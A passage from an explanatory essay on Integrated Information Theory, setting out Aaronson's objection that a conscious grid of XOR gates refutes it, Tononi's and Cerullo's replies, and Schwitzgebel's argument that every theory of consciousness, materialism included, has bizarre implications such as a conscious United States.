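The objection shows an important difference between Aaronson's fixed points and those of thermometry. People had felt both boiling water and ice, but we have direct knowledge only of a conscious system, our own. Nobody has observed that a rock lacks experience, and we infer even our own unconsciousness under anaesthesia afterwards, partly from a gap in our memory.

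Still, McKenty's kettle example weakens the case against a conscious grid without providing any evidence for one. The example is persuasive partly because we already know, from touching them, that frying pans can be hot. Someone who had only ever felt heat in a kettle would still need a reason to believe a theory on which frying pans get hot. McKenty also grants that consciousness might be confined to systems like us, in which case our judgement about the grid would be right.

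### Whales and fish

The idea that confident judgements fix the meaning of a word faces another difficulty. English speakers used to call whales fish, and many would have given a whale as a clear example of one. If their usage fixed the meaning of "fish", then whales were fish in their sense of the word, and the biologists who denied it were talking about something else. It seems better to say that the speakers were wrong, because they were trying to talk about a natural kind of animal. Whales breathe air and suckle their young, so they do not belong to the same kind as cod and herring.

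David Lewis's work on meaning explains how this sort of mistake is possible. On his account, a word refers to the property that best combines fitting the way people use the word with being natural. A property is more natural the more genuinely alike the things that have it are. A natural property that fits nearly all of our usage can therefore be a better candidate than an artificial one that fits all of it. We are then mistaken wherever our usage departs from the natural property, however confident we feel.

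A commenter called Jochen gave an example that fits Aaronson's analogy. Someone listing paradigm cases of heat might include the feeling of a jalapeño pepper on the tongue. If a thermometer gave the pepper a low reading, the right conclusion would be that the pepper never belonged on the list, not that the thermometer was faulty.

Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, uses this approach to defend the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, which most philosophers have abandoned. Suppose you look at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Your belief about the time is true, and you have a good reason for it, but most philosophers judge that you do not know the time. Cases like this, called Gettier cases, persuaded them to give up the theory. Weatherson argues that this may have been a mistake, because respecting the intuition means replacing a simple,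 systematic and largely successful theory with a complicated and idiosyncratic one. He suggests that perhaps we should keep the theory and explain why the intuition misleads us.

A theory's simplicity still does not justify ignoring intuitions altogether. Weatherson considers the theory that a person knows every truth. It is admirably simple, but it conflicts with our judgements about almost every case, and for that reason it is false. Intuitions also differ in strength, so conflict with a weak one counts less against a theory. Many people also think that a counterexample matters less the more obscure or fantastic it is.

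A defender of IIT could say that the grid is like the whale. On this view, integrated information is a natural property that fits most of our confident judgements about consciousness, and the grid is one of the few cases where our use of the word "conscious" doesn't match that property. The grid is also very unlike the things people ordinarily call conscious.

The weak point in this defence is the claim that Φ is natural. Another reader had observed that a formal definition is more convincing when several different approaches lead to it. Turing machines and the lambda calculus, for example, are very different models of computation, but they can compute the same functions. Aaronson agreed, and objected that he knew of no second approach that led to Φ and nothing else that made it stand out mathematically. The repeated changes to Φ's definition are another reason to doubt that it is natural.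 Lewis's approach shows that a correct theory could contradict a confident judgement, but it helps IIT only if Φ measures something natural.

Naturalness does not always settle the matter, either. If natural groups of animals are complete branches of the evolutionary tree, the smallest branch that contains all fish also contains whales and humans.

### Is the grid a paradigm case?

A theory that implies no waking person is conscious would not be about consciousness. Aaronson and Chalmers can agree on this, because both hold that we understand the word largely from our own case. But this doesn't show that the grid's lack of consciousness also helps determine what the word means.

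People learn the word "conscious" from cases such as being awake, falling asleep and fainting. They already understood it before 2014, when very few had thought about a grid of XOR gates. Aaronson could reply that the grid belongs with familiar things like rocks and walls. But we understand what panpsychists claim when they attribute experience to the particles in a wall, and we can argue with them. So the claim that walls are unconscious seems to be a belief about walls rather than part of the word's definition.

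Aaronson allowed that evidence could overturn such a judgement. Peli Grietzer, a commenter on his first post, described a simple theory that correctly derives particular human experiences, such as smelling roses, from brain activity, and that also attributes experiences to bags of potato chips. Aaronson agreed that such a theory would be evidence that the bags were conscious, although he thought it verged on the impossible. If there could be evidence that the bags are conscious, then they are not unconscious by definition, and the judgement that they are unconscious differs from the claim that x² is continuous, which no evidence could count against.

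The meaning of the word does not guarantee that humans are more conscious than the grid either. Boiling water and ice help to fix what "hot" means, but they don't settle what else might be hotter than boiling water. The Sun's corona, a thin outer layer of gas, is more than a million degrees, over a hundred times the temperature of the surface beneath it. This was a surprise, but the astronomers who reported it used "temperature" in its usual sense. However, they could measure the corona's temperature, whereas nobody can measure the grid's consciousness.

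"The grid is not conscious" is therefore an ordinary belief about a remote case. It can still be evidence against IIT, and it may be strong evidence if we have little else to go on. Aaronson treats another odd implication of the theory the same way. Even if a high Φ is necessary but not sufficient for consciousness, a computer with a low Φ could simulate a conscious brain perfectly and experience nothing. Aaronson finds this hard to believe. He says he could accept it if IIT's successes elsewhere forced him to, but he does not think they do.

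## Tononi's case for following the theory against common sense

A week after Aaronson's first post, Tononi sent him a 14-page reply called "Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider (or, the conscious grid)", which Aaronson published and answered. In it, Tononi accepted the theory's verdict that the grid is conscious and argued that we should too.

Aaronson found four arguments in Tononi's reply. One, an appeal to Copernicus, is meant only to weaken the objection from common sense. The other three matter more because they are meant to provide the independent support for IIT that a defender of the conscious grid needs.

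### Copernicus and common sense

Tononi argued that we should judge a theory of consciousness by how well it fits the facts, not by whether it agrees with common sense, which once misled people into thinking that the Sun orbits the Earth. Aaronson appealed to the meaning of the word "consciousness" and also asked what the observable facts about consciousness are supposed to be. Astronomers who disagreed about whether the Sun orbits the Earth could still agree about where it appeared in the sky.

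The example shows that an obvious belief can be false, but not which obvious beliefs are. Copernicus's supporters could also explain that the Sun seems to move because the turning Earth carries us with it. A similar defence of IIT would explain why a conscious grid seems unconscious. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, point out that we usually attribute consciousness to others because of their reports or their resemblance to us. The grid offers neither, so it would seem unconscious to us whether or not it was. This explanation makes the intuition weaker evidence against IIT, but it gives no reason to think that the grid is conscious.

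Tononi also denied that everyone shares the intuition. *The Problem with Phi* (Cerullo, 2015) reports that he and many other people, by his account, find it intuitive that a grid of XOR gates could be conscious, or even a single photodiode, a sensor that only distinguishes light from dark. Tononi and Koch describe the photodiode's "modicum of experience" as a consequence of IIT that violates common intuitions, but this is compatible with his statement, since many people can hold an uncommon view. However, someone who has spent years developing a theory may come to find its consequences natural, and an intuition acquired that way doesn't independently support the theory. Tononi's report is mainly evidence that not everyone agrees about the grid.

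Tononi and Koch, like Griffith, compare consciousness to heat, and point out that matter one degree above absolute zero still contains some heat. The comparison may make a photodiode's trace of experience easier to accept, but not the high Φ of a very large grid.

### From axioms to postulates

Tononi starts with experience, whereas many researchers start with the brain and ask which activity accompanies consciousness. He asks which features every possible experience has, and then what a physical system would have to be like to account for them. He calls the features axioms and the physical requirements postulates.

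The current version, from Tononi and Boly, begins with the fact that experience exists. They match this with the requirement that a physical system have cause-effect power, meaning that it can affect things and be affected. They then add five more pairs of facts and requirements.

| Property | Axiom: every experience … | Postulate: the cause-effect power of a conscious system … |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | exists for the one who has it | acts within the system itself |
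| Information | is one specific experience | selects a specific cause and effect in the system's present state |
| Integration | is a single whole | belongs to the whole and cannot be reduced to separate parts |
| Exclusion | contains all it contains, no less and no more | belongs to a definite set of units |
| Composition | has parts that stand in relations to one another | has a structure, because groups of units have causes and effects that overlap |

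None of the postulates requires senses, intelligence or behaviour, so a system that does nothing useful, such as a grid, can satisfy all of them.

Tononi and Boly test an axiom by asking the reader to imagine an exception to it. An exception to the unity of experience would be an experience that contains a flash and a bang as two independent parts. They argue that if you experience both, you have a single experience of a "flashbang". If you experience one half of a scene and I experience the other, there are two experiences, not one divided experience. They conclude that the unity of experience is irrefutable.

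Every experience may be unified, but perhaps only because we wouldn't call something one experience unless it was. In that case the axiom is safe because it is close to a definition, and it is unclear how much it can tell us about brains or circuits. An experience often has features that its physical basis lacks. A person can see red without having red neurons, so we need a reason to think that a unified experience requires a causally unified set of neurons. Tononi and Koch called the postulates assumptions and acknowledged that nobody had proved that the axioms lead to these postulates and no others.

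Even if every conscious system satisfies the postulates, a system that satisfies them might not be conscious. The verdict that the grid is conscious therefore depends on the postulates also being sufficient for consciousness. Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024), in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, state that the properties in the postulates are both necessary and sufficient, but introspection cannot establish that they are sufficient. Cerullo likewise objects that Tononi's analysis of experience could show at most that integrated information is necessary.

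Defenders of IIT have a different argument for sufficiency. They propose that an experience is identical to a certain causal structure, and that this identity accounts for every feature of the experience. We then have to judge the identity by how much it explains, so the axioms alone cannot support the verdict on the grid.

### From postulates to Φ

Aaronson found some of the postulates plausible, but said he was far less confident in them than in the claim that you and I are conscious and his toaster is not. He also could not find a derivation of Φ from them. For instance, he asked why the calculation should consider divisions into two parts but not three. He added that if the postulates determined Φ, its definition should not have needed repeated upgrades.

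IIT researchers have since answered part of this complaint. Calculating Φ requires a measure of how much a cut changes the probabilities of a system's states. Version 3.0 borrowed a general-purpose measure called the earth mover's distance, which treats two sets of probabilities as piles of earth and asks how much work it takes to turn one pile into the other. Haun and Tononi (2019), in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, replaced it with the "intrinsic difference". If a state has probability p before the cut and q after it, its contribution is the size of

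p log(p/q)

and the intrinsic difference is the largest such contribution from any state. Haun and Tononi report a proof by Barbosa and colleagues that this is the only measure that follows from the postulates.

That removes one arbitrary choice, but others remain. Tononi and Boly say that formulating the postulates relies on several assumptions and principles besides the axioms. Someone could therefore accept all the axioms and still reject Φ.

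The axioms have changed as well. In 2015 the axiom of exclusion included the claim that every experience flows at a particular speed, but Tononi and Boly now think some experiences do not feel as if they flow in time at all. They also call the axioms irrefutable, although in 2015 Tononi and Koch left open whether the axioms were valid, complete and independent.

The axiom of information is weaker than it used to be. In version 3.0, the axiom was that an experience of pure darkness is what it is because it differs from an immense number of other experiences. The idea came from comparing a photodiode with a person in a dark room. The photodiode rules out only light, whereas the person also rules out every other scene they could have seen. Cerullo objected that introspection may show that experiences differ from one another, but not that an experience arises from ruling out the others. The current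 axiom is only that each experience is specific, and its difference from others is treated as a consequence.

These may be improvements, but they make it harder to contrast the certainty of the axioms with the unreliability of common sense. We accept an axiom because it seems undeniable when we reflect on our experience, and Tononi and his colleagues have already revised some claims that once seemed undeniable to them.

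### The cerebellum

Tononi wanted to judge a theory mainly by whether it explains well-established facts about consciousness and the brain. His leading example is the cerebellum, which sits at the back of the brain and helps coordinate movement. It has about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cerebral cortex. Yet Tononi and Koch report that patients who lose part or nearly all of it have slurred speech and an unsteady gait, but do not complain of any loss of consciousness. Removing the cortex does eliminate consciousness, and the number of neurons can't explain this difference.

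IIT explains it by how the neurons connect. The cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently, so it generates little integrated information. The areas of the cortex specialise in different tasks but also interact quickly and effectively, which gives the cortex a high Φ. Tononi and Koch explain losses of consciousness in a similar way. In deep sleep the brain stays active, but interactions between cortical regions become weak or stereotyped. During a generalised seizure, neural activity is intense but so uniform that it carries little information.

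Aaronson thought this argument was inconsistent, because Tononi assumed that the cerebellum is unconscious after refusing to let him assume the same about the grid. If Tononi can count the cerebellum's lack of consciousness as a fact that supports IIT, Aaronson can count the grid's as a fact that refutes it. The cerebellum might have rich experiences of its own, which are destroyed when it is removed without the patient noticing. Aaronson said he would be a million times more inclined to attribute consciousness to the cerebellum than to the grid, because he could imagine neuroscientists discovering hidden forms of intelligence in it.

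A commenter named Matt replied that Tononi needed only a weaker claim. We have direct evidence that the cerebellum doesn't contribute to *our* consciousness, the kind a person can report. IIT is supposed to identify the boundaries of a conscious system, so we can test it by checking whether it places the cerebellum outside the system that has our experiences. This test doesn't settle whether the cerebellum also has a separate consciousness.

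Aaronson had noticed that Tononi wrote only of "our" consciousness, but thought it made no difference. He argued that the cerebellum's low Φ can support IIT only if the absence of our consciousness there suggests that there is no consciousness there at all. If we may make that inference, the grid's high Φ must be at least suggestive evidence against IIT.

Matt's answer is stronger than Aaronson allowed, because IIT does not require that a brain contain only one conscious system. Tononi and Koch accept that smaller ones might exist alongside the main one. They point to split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the connection between the hemispheres. The speaking hemisphere is unaware of a second consciousness that experimenters can detect. Tononi and Koch also expect some small group of neurons to keep a little Φ during dreamless sleep. So IIT can pass a test about which parts of the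 brain contribute to a patient's reported experience, even if we leave open what else in that brain is conscious.

But this defence also limits what we can infer about the grid from the cerebellum. We can learn from a patient's report which parts of the brain contribute to the experiences being reported, but not whether a separate system with a high Φ that can't report anything, such as the grid, has experiences too. To apply the cerebellum result to the grid, we have to assume that whatever sets the boundaries of consciousness inside a brain also produces consciousness everywhere else.

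Tononi and Koch defend this sort of extrapolation as normal scientific practice. They propose to test IIT first on their own consciousness, for example by checking whether Φ collapses under anaesthesia and rises again in dreams. Researchers would then test it on other healthy people and on monkeys trained to give reports. If IIT did well, they could apply it to newborns, photodiodes and machines. Scientists often reason from known cases to unknown ones, but the reasoning is weak if another theory fits the known cases equally well and disagrees about the unknown ones.

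### Cerullo's rival theory

Cerullo invented a theory to show that IIT's successes are easy to match. His "Circular Coordinated Message Theory" identifies consciousness with information that travels in loops. Its counterpart to Φ is Omicron, the amount of information circulating in a whole system minus the amount circulating in a minimal partition of it.

The theory explains the same facts as IIT:

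- A photodiode isn't conscious, because it sends no information around a loop.
- A waking human is highly conscious, because signals circulate between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain.
- The cerebellum contributes nothing, because information can't circulate widely through its separate modules.
- Split-brain patients have two consciousnesses, because each hemisphere keeps its own loops.

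Cerullo doesn't think this theory is true, and calls it trivial. He argues that if a theory made up for the purpose can explain these facts, it is not much of an achievement for IIT to explain them too.

Cerullo gives no formula for circulation, so nobody can calculate Omicron even for a very small circuit. His theory and IIT also seem to conflict over whether a cortex could support experience if most of its neurons were nearly silent. IIT predicts that it could, because a silent neuron can still affect what the system does next. Tononi and Koch suggest that the cortex may come close to this condition in certain meditative states. If consciousness depended on information travelling in loops, one would expect it to fade as the signals stopped. Confirming IIT's surprising prediction would support the theory more than explaining facts already known.

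Cerullo's invented theory might not avoid the verdict on the grid, since neighbouring gates influence each other in both directions, forming many loops. Another of his suggestions is a greater threat to IIT. He asks whether the cerebellum might contribute nothing to consciousness because it supports planned movement, whereas consciousness is associated with functions such as attention and the control of behaviour. This would explain why patients stay conscious without a cerebellum. It would also imply that the grid isn't conscious, since it performs no such functions. The facts about the cerebellum don't favour IIT over this explanation. Tononi needs evidence from cases where the two explanations predict different results, and researchers have since looked for such evidence using brain stimulation and experiments designed to test theories against each other.

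### The blank wall

In his remaining argument, Tononi tries to make a conscious grid seem plausible. He asks us to stare at a blank screen. The experience seems empty, but we are aware at once, without calculating, of many locations and of which ones are left of, above, close to or far from others. Tononi thinks that some physical mechanism must specify all these relations through its causal power, and that a grid of connected units can do so whether the units are on or off. In his view, such a grid creates space from its own point of view, rather than just representing it for an observer.

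Aaronson joked that a rose smelling good to you doesn't mean the rose can smell you. Griffith objected that he had never heard Tononi or Koch imply anything so silly. Aaronson agreed that neither would infer that a thing is conscious from the rich experience someone has when thinking about it, and he apologised for seeming to suggest otherwise. A commenter named Will gave a better reading of the argument, based on the grid in the viewer's brain rather than the wall. On this reading, many of the structures that seem to be associated with consciousness in our own brains look roughly like two-dimensional grids, so perhaps other grids could be conscious too.

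Aaronson's main objection was that looking at a rope is a structured experience too, since he sees some points as further left than others and some as lying between two others. He asked why, under IIT, a mesh of gates on a wall should have experience but a row of gates strung along a rope should not. Will suggested that one-dimensional structures might play no significant role in the brain's consciousness.

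### A simulated line of eight units

Haun and Tononi later developed the argument about space into a calculation. They fully analysed a network arranged in a line rather than a two-dimensional grid, because a short line is much easier to compute.

It had eight units, labelled A to H, each either on or off. Every unit had a connection of strength 1 to itself and of strength ¼ to each neighbour, with only one neighbour for the units at the ends. If x is the total strength of the connections a unit receives from units that are on, its probability of being on at the next step is

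x⁵ / (¼ + x⁵)

These units tend to keep their state, unlike the XOR gates in Tononi's reply. A unit that is on has an 80% chance of staying on even if its neighbours are off, and one that is off has only about an 11% chance of turning on even if both neighbours are on. Haun and Tononi report that changing the rule and the connections did not change the results qualitatively.

Haun and Tononi turned every unit off and examined all 255 possible groups of units. For each group, they looked for the causes and effects it specified within the line, then cut the connections in different ways to see whether the group did anything its parts did not do separately. The 133 groups that did are the line's distinctions, and they found 7,976 relations between pairs of these distinctions.

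They then compared this structure with the experience of space. In their description, the visual field consists of spots of every size. Every spot partly overlaps others so that the shared area and the combined area are also spots. Every spot also contains smaller spots or lies within larger ones. The distinctions of the line are related in the same way. For instance, CDE and DEF share DE and combine to form CDEF, and all four groups are distinctions. Haun and Tononi report that 117 of the 133 distinctions have all these properties. They also tested a network with the same number of units and connections but scrambled wiring. None of its 153 distinctions had all the properties.

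They concluded that grid-like wiring can explain why space feels extended, and that grid-like areas of the cortex probably support our own experience of space. They cite patients who have lost the visual areas on one side of the brain. These patients are typically unaware that half of their visual field is missing, because that half is absent from their experience rather than dark.

Haun and Tononi did not calculate Φ, because they were studying the quality of experience and not its quantity. So they did not establish that the line as a whole would count as conscious under IIT. They illustrated a two-dimensional version with a grid in which each unit connects to itself and six neighbours, and argued that the same relations would hold there. But they did not calculate the grid's full structure, and its units were not XOR gates.

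Their choice of a line answers the charge of inconsistency in Aaronson's rope example. A line has the right sort of structure for an experience of space in one dimension, so the wall and the rope need not differ in principle under IIT. Mayeux's proof that rings of XOR units can have an enormous Φ also supports this answer. But the answer makes a conscious row of gates more plausible under IIT, and Aaronson would presumably find that just as absurd as a conscious grid.

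A larger difficulty is that many things share the structure of experienced space. Stretches of the alphabet also overlap, combine and contain one another, but the alphabet is not conscious. Haun and Tononi can reply that these stretches are abstract, whereas each distinction in their network has real causes and effects. That difference is important, but the critics dispute whether such a causal structure is enough for experience. The grid-like areas of the cortex might explain why a conscious person's experience is spatial without being conscious on their own, just as a lens helps explain why a photograph is sharp but can't take one by itself.

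In *Of maps and grids*, Grasso, Haun and Tononi compare two model networks that can both direct the eyes towards a stimulus. Neighbouring units are connected in only one of the networks. They argue that only the connected network can account for the experience of seeing the stimulus at a location. The comparison shows that two systems can perform the same task with different causal structures, but it would not persuade someone who thinks neither network sees anything.

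The account also predicts that if the connections between neighbouring neurons in the visual cortex changed in strength, the distances people experience should change even if the neurons' activity did not. Haun and Tononi describe an experiment that repeatedly presented points at two positions simultaneously to strengthen the connections between the corresponding places in the cortex. Afterwards, points at other positions, further apart, looked closer together than before. This fits the prediction, but it is evidence about how space looks to people who are already conscious, not about whether a grid has any experience.

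As a compromise, Cerullo suggests that IIT may describe a "noncognitive" kind of consciousness, which a grid could have without the awareness, memory and control of behaviour that accompany consciousness in mammals. Tononi and Aaronson could then both be right, because the grid would be conscious in this sense but not in the ordinary one. Tononi can't easily accept this compromise, because his blank-wall argument relies on the grid's experience being similar to part of our own.

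### How IIT's authors defend such verdicts now

Tononi and Boly still hold that we should judge an unfamiliar system by applying the theory. They argue that if we trust IIT because of how well it does in our own case, we should accept what follows from it.

They also reject the assumption that a conscious system must do something intelligent. Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021), in *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, had argued that science can explain more than objective properties such as behaviour. Tononi and Boly describe computers that could match our behaviour without sharing our experiences. The grid would be the reverse case, with experience but no useful behaviour. Someone who accepts their reason for denying consciousness to an intelligent computer can't deny that the grid is conscious merely because it is unintelligent.

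Tononi and Boly soften some of IIT's other implications. They use the term "ontological dust" for the many tiny systems outside the brain's main conscious system that satisfy the postulates, and say that these would not be conscious in any meaningful way. This makes the photodiode less troubling, but the description would not apply to a large grid with a high Φ.

They also go further than Tononi's reply to Aaronson by holding that only conscious things genuinely exist, and that tables, planets and stars probably exist only in relation to something else. So if a grid is conscious, it genuinely exists in a way that a planet does not. Anyone who accepts their whole position because IIT explains human consciousness has to accept this as well, though human reports can test neither this claim nor whether the grid is conscious.

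## Schwitzgebel's case that every theory of consciousness is bizarre

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, argues that every theory of consciousness conflicts with common sense once someone works it out in enough detail, and that the true theory will too. People who reject IIT because of the grid presumably hope that a better theory will have more sensible consequences, and he thinks this hope is misplaced.

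Schwitzgebel got the idea from Chalmers's 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*, which challenges the view that everything is physical. In *My Reaction to David Chalmers's The Conscious Mind, 18 Years Later* (2014), he says the book persuaded him that anyone who avoids Chalmers's strange conclusions has to accept others that seem "at least equally bizarre", although it did not convert him to Chalmers's view. Unlike Chalmers, he doubts that we have good grounds for choosing among these conclusions.

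### Bizarre and dubious

In *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind* (2014), Schwitzgebel calls a claim bizarre if it is contrary to common sense, meaning that most people without special training on the issue confidently believe it is false. The belief can be implicit. Few people have wondered whether a grid of XOR gates is conscious, but most would presumably deny it if asked.

Bizarre claims can be true. Relativity implies that a twin who travels at nearly the speed of light comes home younger than the twin who stayed behind, and physicists have compelling evidence for relativity. Schwitzgebel objects only to believing bizarre claims that have little evidence behind them, such as the claim that the world began five minutes ago.

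A claim is dubious if the evidence does not compel us to believe it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Schwitzgebel said that nothing rationally forces us to accept one such theory over all its competitors. A dubious theory may still be the best one available, and it need not be improbable.

In 2014 Schwitzgebel called claims "crazy" if they were both bizarre and dubious. Copernicus's theory was crazy in this sense at first. It became merely bizarre when the evidence for it grew compelling, and eventually common sense changed to fit it.

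Crazyism about a subject is the view that something crazy must be among the core truths about it. We could know this without knowing which crazy thing is true, for example if one of four theories must be right, all four are bizarre, and the evidence does not settle which to believe. Schwitzgebel thinks quantum mechanics may be in this position. On one interpretation, reality constantly splits into many worlds, and the rival interpretations may be just as strange and unproven. He argues that the relation between mind and matter is in this position too.

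### Four kinds of theory

Schwitzgebel sorts theories of mind and matter into four kinds and looks for the strange consequences of each.

Materialists hold that everything consists of material stuff, such as particles and fields. Schwitzgebel thinks they have to say something bizarre once they go into detail. Francis Crick, for example, identified human consciousness with 40-hertz oscillations in certain neurons, and reported that popular audiences vigorously resisted the idea. Schwitzgebel does not call materialism bizarre in itself, because it is hard to tell how confidently most people reject it.

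Pain shows how a materialist can run out of commonsense options. If pain is a particular state of the brain, then a Martian with hydraulics in place of neurons can't feel it, however much it screams when injured. If pain is instead whatever state results from injury and makes a creature protect itself, then a huge contraption of beer cans, wire and windmills could be in pain, provided its parts affected one another in the right way. But a "madman" imagined by David Lewis could not, because his pain comes from moderate exercise on an empty stomach and makes him snap his fingers and concentrate on mathematics.

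Lewis proposed that people are in pain when they are in the state that *normally* plays this role in their population. The Martian and the madman can then both feel pain, but whether you are in pain now depends on other people. In *The Weirdness of the World* (2024), Schwitzgebel imagines a tyrant in pain who kills everyone in whom his current brain state plays the role of pain, sparing a minority in whom it plays the role of a tickle. On Lewis's view, the tyrant's pain would turn into a tickle, although nothing in his brain had changed. Other materialists say that pain depends on the role the state played in the creature's ancestors. On that view, two people with identical brains could be screaming equally loudly while only one was in pain. Schwitzgebel allows that some theory might avoid all these results, but he has not seen one.

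Dualists hold that people have immaterial souls as well as bodies. If the soul affects the brain, then neurons sometimes fire because of nonphysical events, which conflicts with what scientists believe about neurons. If it does not, your decisions never move your body.

Dualists also have to say which things have souls. If only humans do and consciousness requires a soul, dogs feel nothing. If everything does, a lone hydrogen atom is conscious. If there is a sharp line among animals, toads might have souls while frogs don't. If the boundary is gradual, some animals half have an immaterial soul, and it is unclear what that could mean.

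Famous dualists had these problems too. Descartes held that animals have no more experience than a cleverly made machine. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century philosopher known for defending common sense, attributed souls to vegetables. He also believed that material objects cannot move anything without the help of immaterial beings, and admitted that ordinary people thought otherwise.

Idealists hold that only minds and their ideas exist. This claim is itself bizarre. George Berkeley, the best-known idealist, recognised this when he noted how many people believe that houses and mountains exist unperceived.

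Views of the fourth kind combine the other three or reject them all. Chalmers tentatively favours a view on which even thermostats have experience, or something close to it, but this experience has no effect on what they do. Other philosophers say the whole debate is meaningless. If they are right, there is no fact about whether some immaterial part of you might survive your death, though most people think there is.

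### Why common sense may be impossible to satisfy

Schwitzgebel thinks this record needs explaining. In an interview quoted by Mind Matters (2024), he said that centuries of attempts to solve the mind–body problem give reason to think there is "no solution to consciousness that does not have bizarre implications".

Schwitzgebel considers why philosophers haven't produced a thoroughly commonsensical theory. One possible explanation is that they could, but nobody wants to because the theory would be dull. He replies that it should appeal to at least a few philosophers, if only as something to argue against. Another is that such a theory exists but is hard to find. He replies that philosophers have looked for centuries without producing steadily less bizarre theories, and that some of the most thorough, such as Leibniz and Lewis, ended up with the strangest ones.

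His preferred explanation is that common sense about the mind is incoherent. The dualist's question about who has a soul illustrates this. By common sense, souls must belong to humans alone, to everything, or to some animals with either a sharp or a gradual boundary, yet each of these four answers also conflicts with common sense. These judgments can't all be true, so any consistent theory has to contradict common sense somewhere.

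Schwitzgebel thinks we should not be surprised that every theory of consciousness is bizarre. Common sense works well for picking berries or planning parties, but it has done badly in physics, probability theory and evolutionary biology. Our evolutionary history and social lives gave us little need for accurate opinions about whether Martians or beer cans are conscious.

### Is the United States conscious?

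His most detailed example is an argument that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. He means this literally. The country would have experiences of its own, beyond those of the people in it. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Rabbits are conscious.
2. Aliens who behaved as intelligently as we do would be conscious, even if their bodies were very unlike ours.
3. This would remain true if their parts were scattered through space or were themselves animals.
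4. The United States has the features that materialists think make brains conscious, at least to the degree that rabbits have them.
5. So, if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

The first step matters because it means a group need not be as clever as a person to be conscious. To support the third, Schwitzgebel imagines two species. "Supersquids" have brains spread through a thousand tentacles, which can detach and swim away while exchanging light signals fast enough to keep thinking as one. "Antheads" look like woolly mammoths, but have ten million tiny insects in their heads and humps instead of neurons. Antheads enjoy Shakespeare's plays, although no single insect understands them. Schwitzgebel thinks materialists should accept that both species are conscious, and that anyone who still resists the idea that the United States is conscious may be prejudiced against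 things with gaps between their parts.

The fourth step depends on what is special about brains. In *Consciousness, cosmology, and the collapse of common sense*, an essay for general readers, he lists the usual materialist answers: brains process huge amounts of information, guide sophisticated responses to opportunities and threats, and represent both themselves and the world, all within a rich physical and social environment.

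The United States seems to do these things as well. Its army goes around a mountain instead of crashing into it. It watches for asteroids, counts its residents, announces its positions and negotiates with other countries. Schwitzgebel also compares quantities of information. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with around 1,000 connections, for a total of 10¹⁴. The country has about 300 million people, each with roughly 100 million light-sensitive cells in an eye, and much of what they see is the work of other people. If one three-hundredth of this stimulation counts as communication between people, the total is again 10¹⁴. The comparison is loose, since a light-sensitive cell is not much like a connection between two neurons. Schwitzgebel relies more on how the country uses information, because a large download would not be conscious however many bits it contained.

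The second step needs support too, since someone might think that consciousness requires carbon or neurons. In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), Schwitzgebel rejects the argument that only consciousness could explain the aliens' sophisticated behaviour, because people do many complicated things unconsciously, such as keeping their balance. He prefers a principle he developed with Jeremy Pober, that we should assume we are not special unless we have evidence that we are. If a thousand species scattered across the universe all had language, long-term plans and complex societies, but only humans were conscious, we would be suspiciously special, as if we had turned out to live at the exact centre of the universe.

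Tononi also appealed to Copernicus, but this version of the appeal doesn't support the claim that the grid is conscious. The principle here is that we shouldn't privilege ourselves among beings that behave in sophisticated ways, and the grid is not one of them.

### Ways out

A materialist could deny that anyone is conscious, but this seems at least as bizarre as a conscious country. Requiring language would rule out dogs and human infants, and might not rule out a country, since countries issue statements. Requiring neurons would mean denying that the supersquids are conscious. Ned Block and John Searle require only something relevantly like a human brain, which leaves room for conscious aliens. They do not say which features matter, and Schwitzgebel replies that the United States has the features that the best-developed answers require.

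Chalmers suggested a better objection, without endorsing it: the country's intelligence may come mostly from what happens inside individual people and only slightly from how they interact. A mammoth steered by two small people talking to each other would behave intelligently, but only because its drivers are intelligent, so we would have little reason to suppose that it has a mind of its own. Schwitzgebel answers that a rabbit may also spot a snake largely through its visual subsystems, which then pass on the result, and that 300 million people exchange far more information than two.

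The objection is not decisive, as this reply shows, but it still has some force. A single American can plan, recognise threats and describe the country, whereas a rabbit's visual subsystem can't direct the rabbit's behaviour by itself. The United States may therefore get more of its apparent intelligence from its parts than a rabbit does. Even a materialist can reasonably doubt that the country is *probably* conscious.

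Schwitzgebel does not conclude that the United States is conscious. To show that materialism is bizarre, he needs only to show that every materialist must accept either a conscious country or something else that conflicts with common sense. But his replies mostly show that each way of avoiding a conscious country leads to an unwelcome verdict about some imaginary case. For example, if consciousness requires fast, synchronised processing, then a planet-sized alien that thinks over hours instead of milliseconds would feel nothing. Many people may have no confident opinion about such an alien, and if so, denying that it is conscious would not be bizarre by Schwitzgebel's own definition.

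### How IIT avoids a conscious country

IIT need not count a country as conscious, because under its exclusion rule a system that overlaps with a more integrated one is not conscious. If even one citizen's brain is more integrated than the whole country, the country has no experiences.

Schwitzgebel thinks the rule is poorly supported. Tononi defended it partly by appealing to simplicity and partly by saying that it is counterintuitive for two people talking to form an additional mind. Schwitzgebel thinks Tononi can't rely on that intuition, because he also attributes experience to a photodiode, which is counterintuitive too.

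The rule has strange results of its own. An election with many ballot measures could be organised so that the electorate integrates more information as people vote. At some point a single extra ballot could make the electorate more integrated than any voter's brain. The electorate would then become conscious, and every voter would instantly lose consciousness while continuing to walk, talk and describe their feelings as before. An ordinary election would probably not do this, because votes mostly flow one way, into a count, and IIT requires influence in both directions. But the theory allows it in a suitably arranged electorate.

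Block had raised a similar problem for the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who held that no conscious being can have conscious parts. If a tiny conscious creature entered your brain and took over the job of one neuron, then on Putnam's rule you would lose consciousness, even if you behaved exactly as before.

A defender of IIT who already accepts a conscious grid might also accept unconscious voters, but could not then claim that the exclusion rule brings the theory closer to common sense. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Schwitzgebel lists both the grid and the effects of the exclusion rule among IIT's unintuitive consequences, but still describes the theory as "not decisively refuted".

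### Universal Bizarreness and Universal Dubiety

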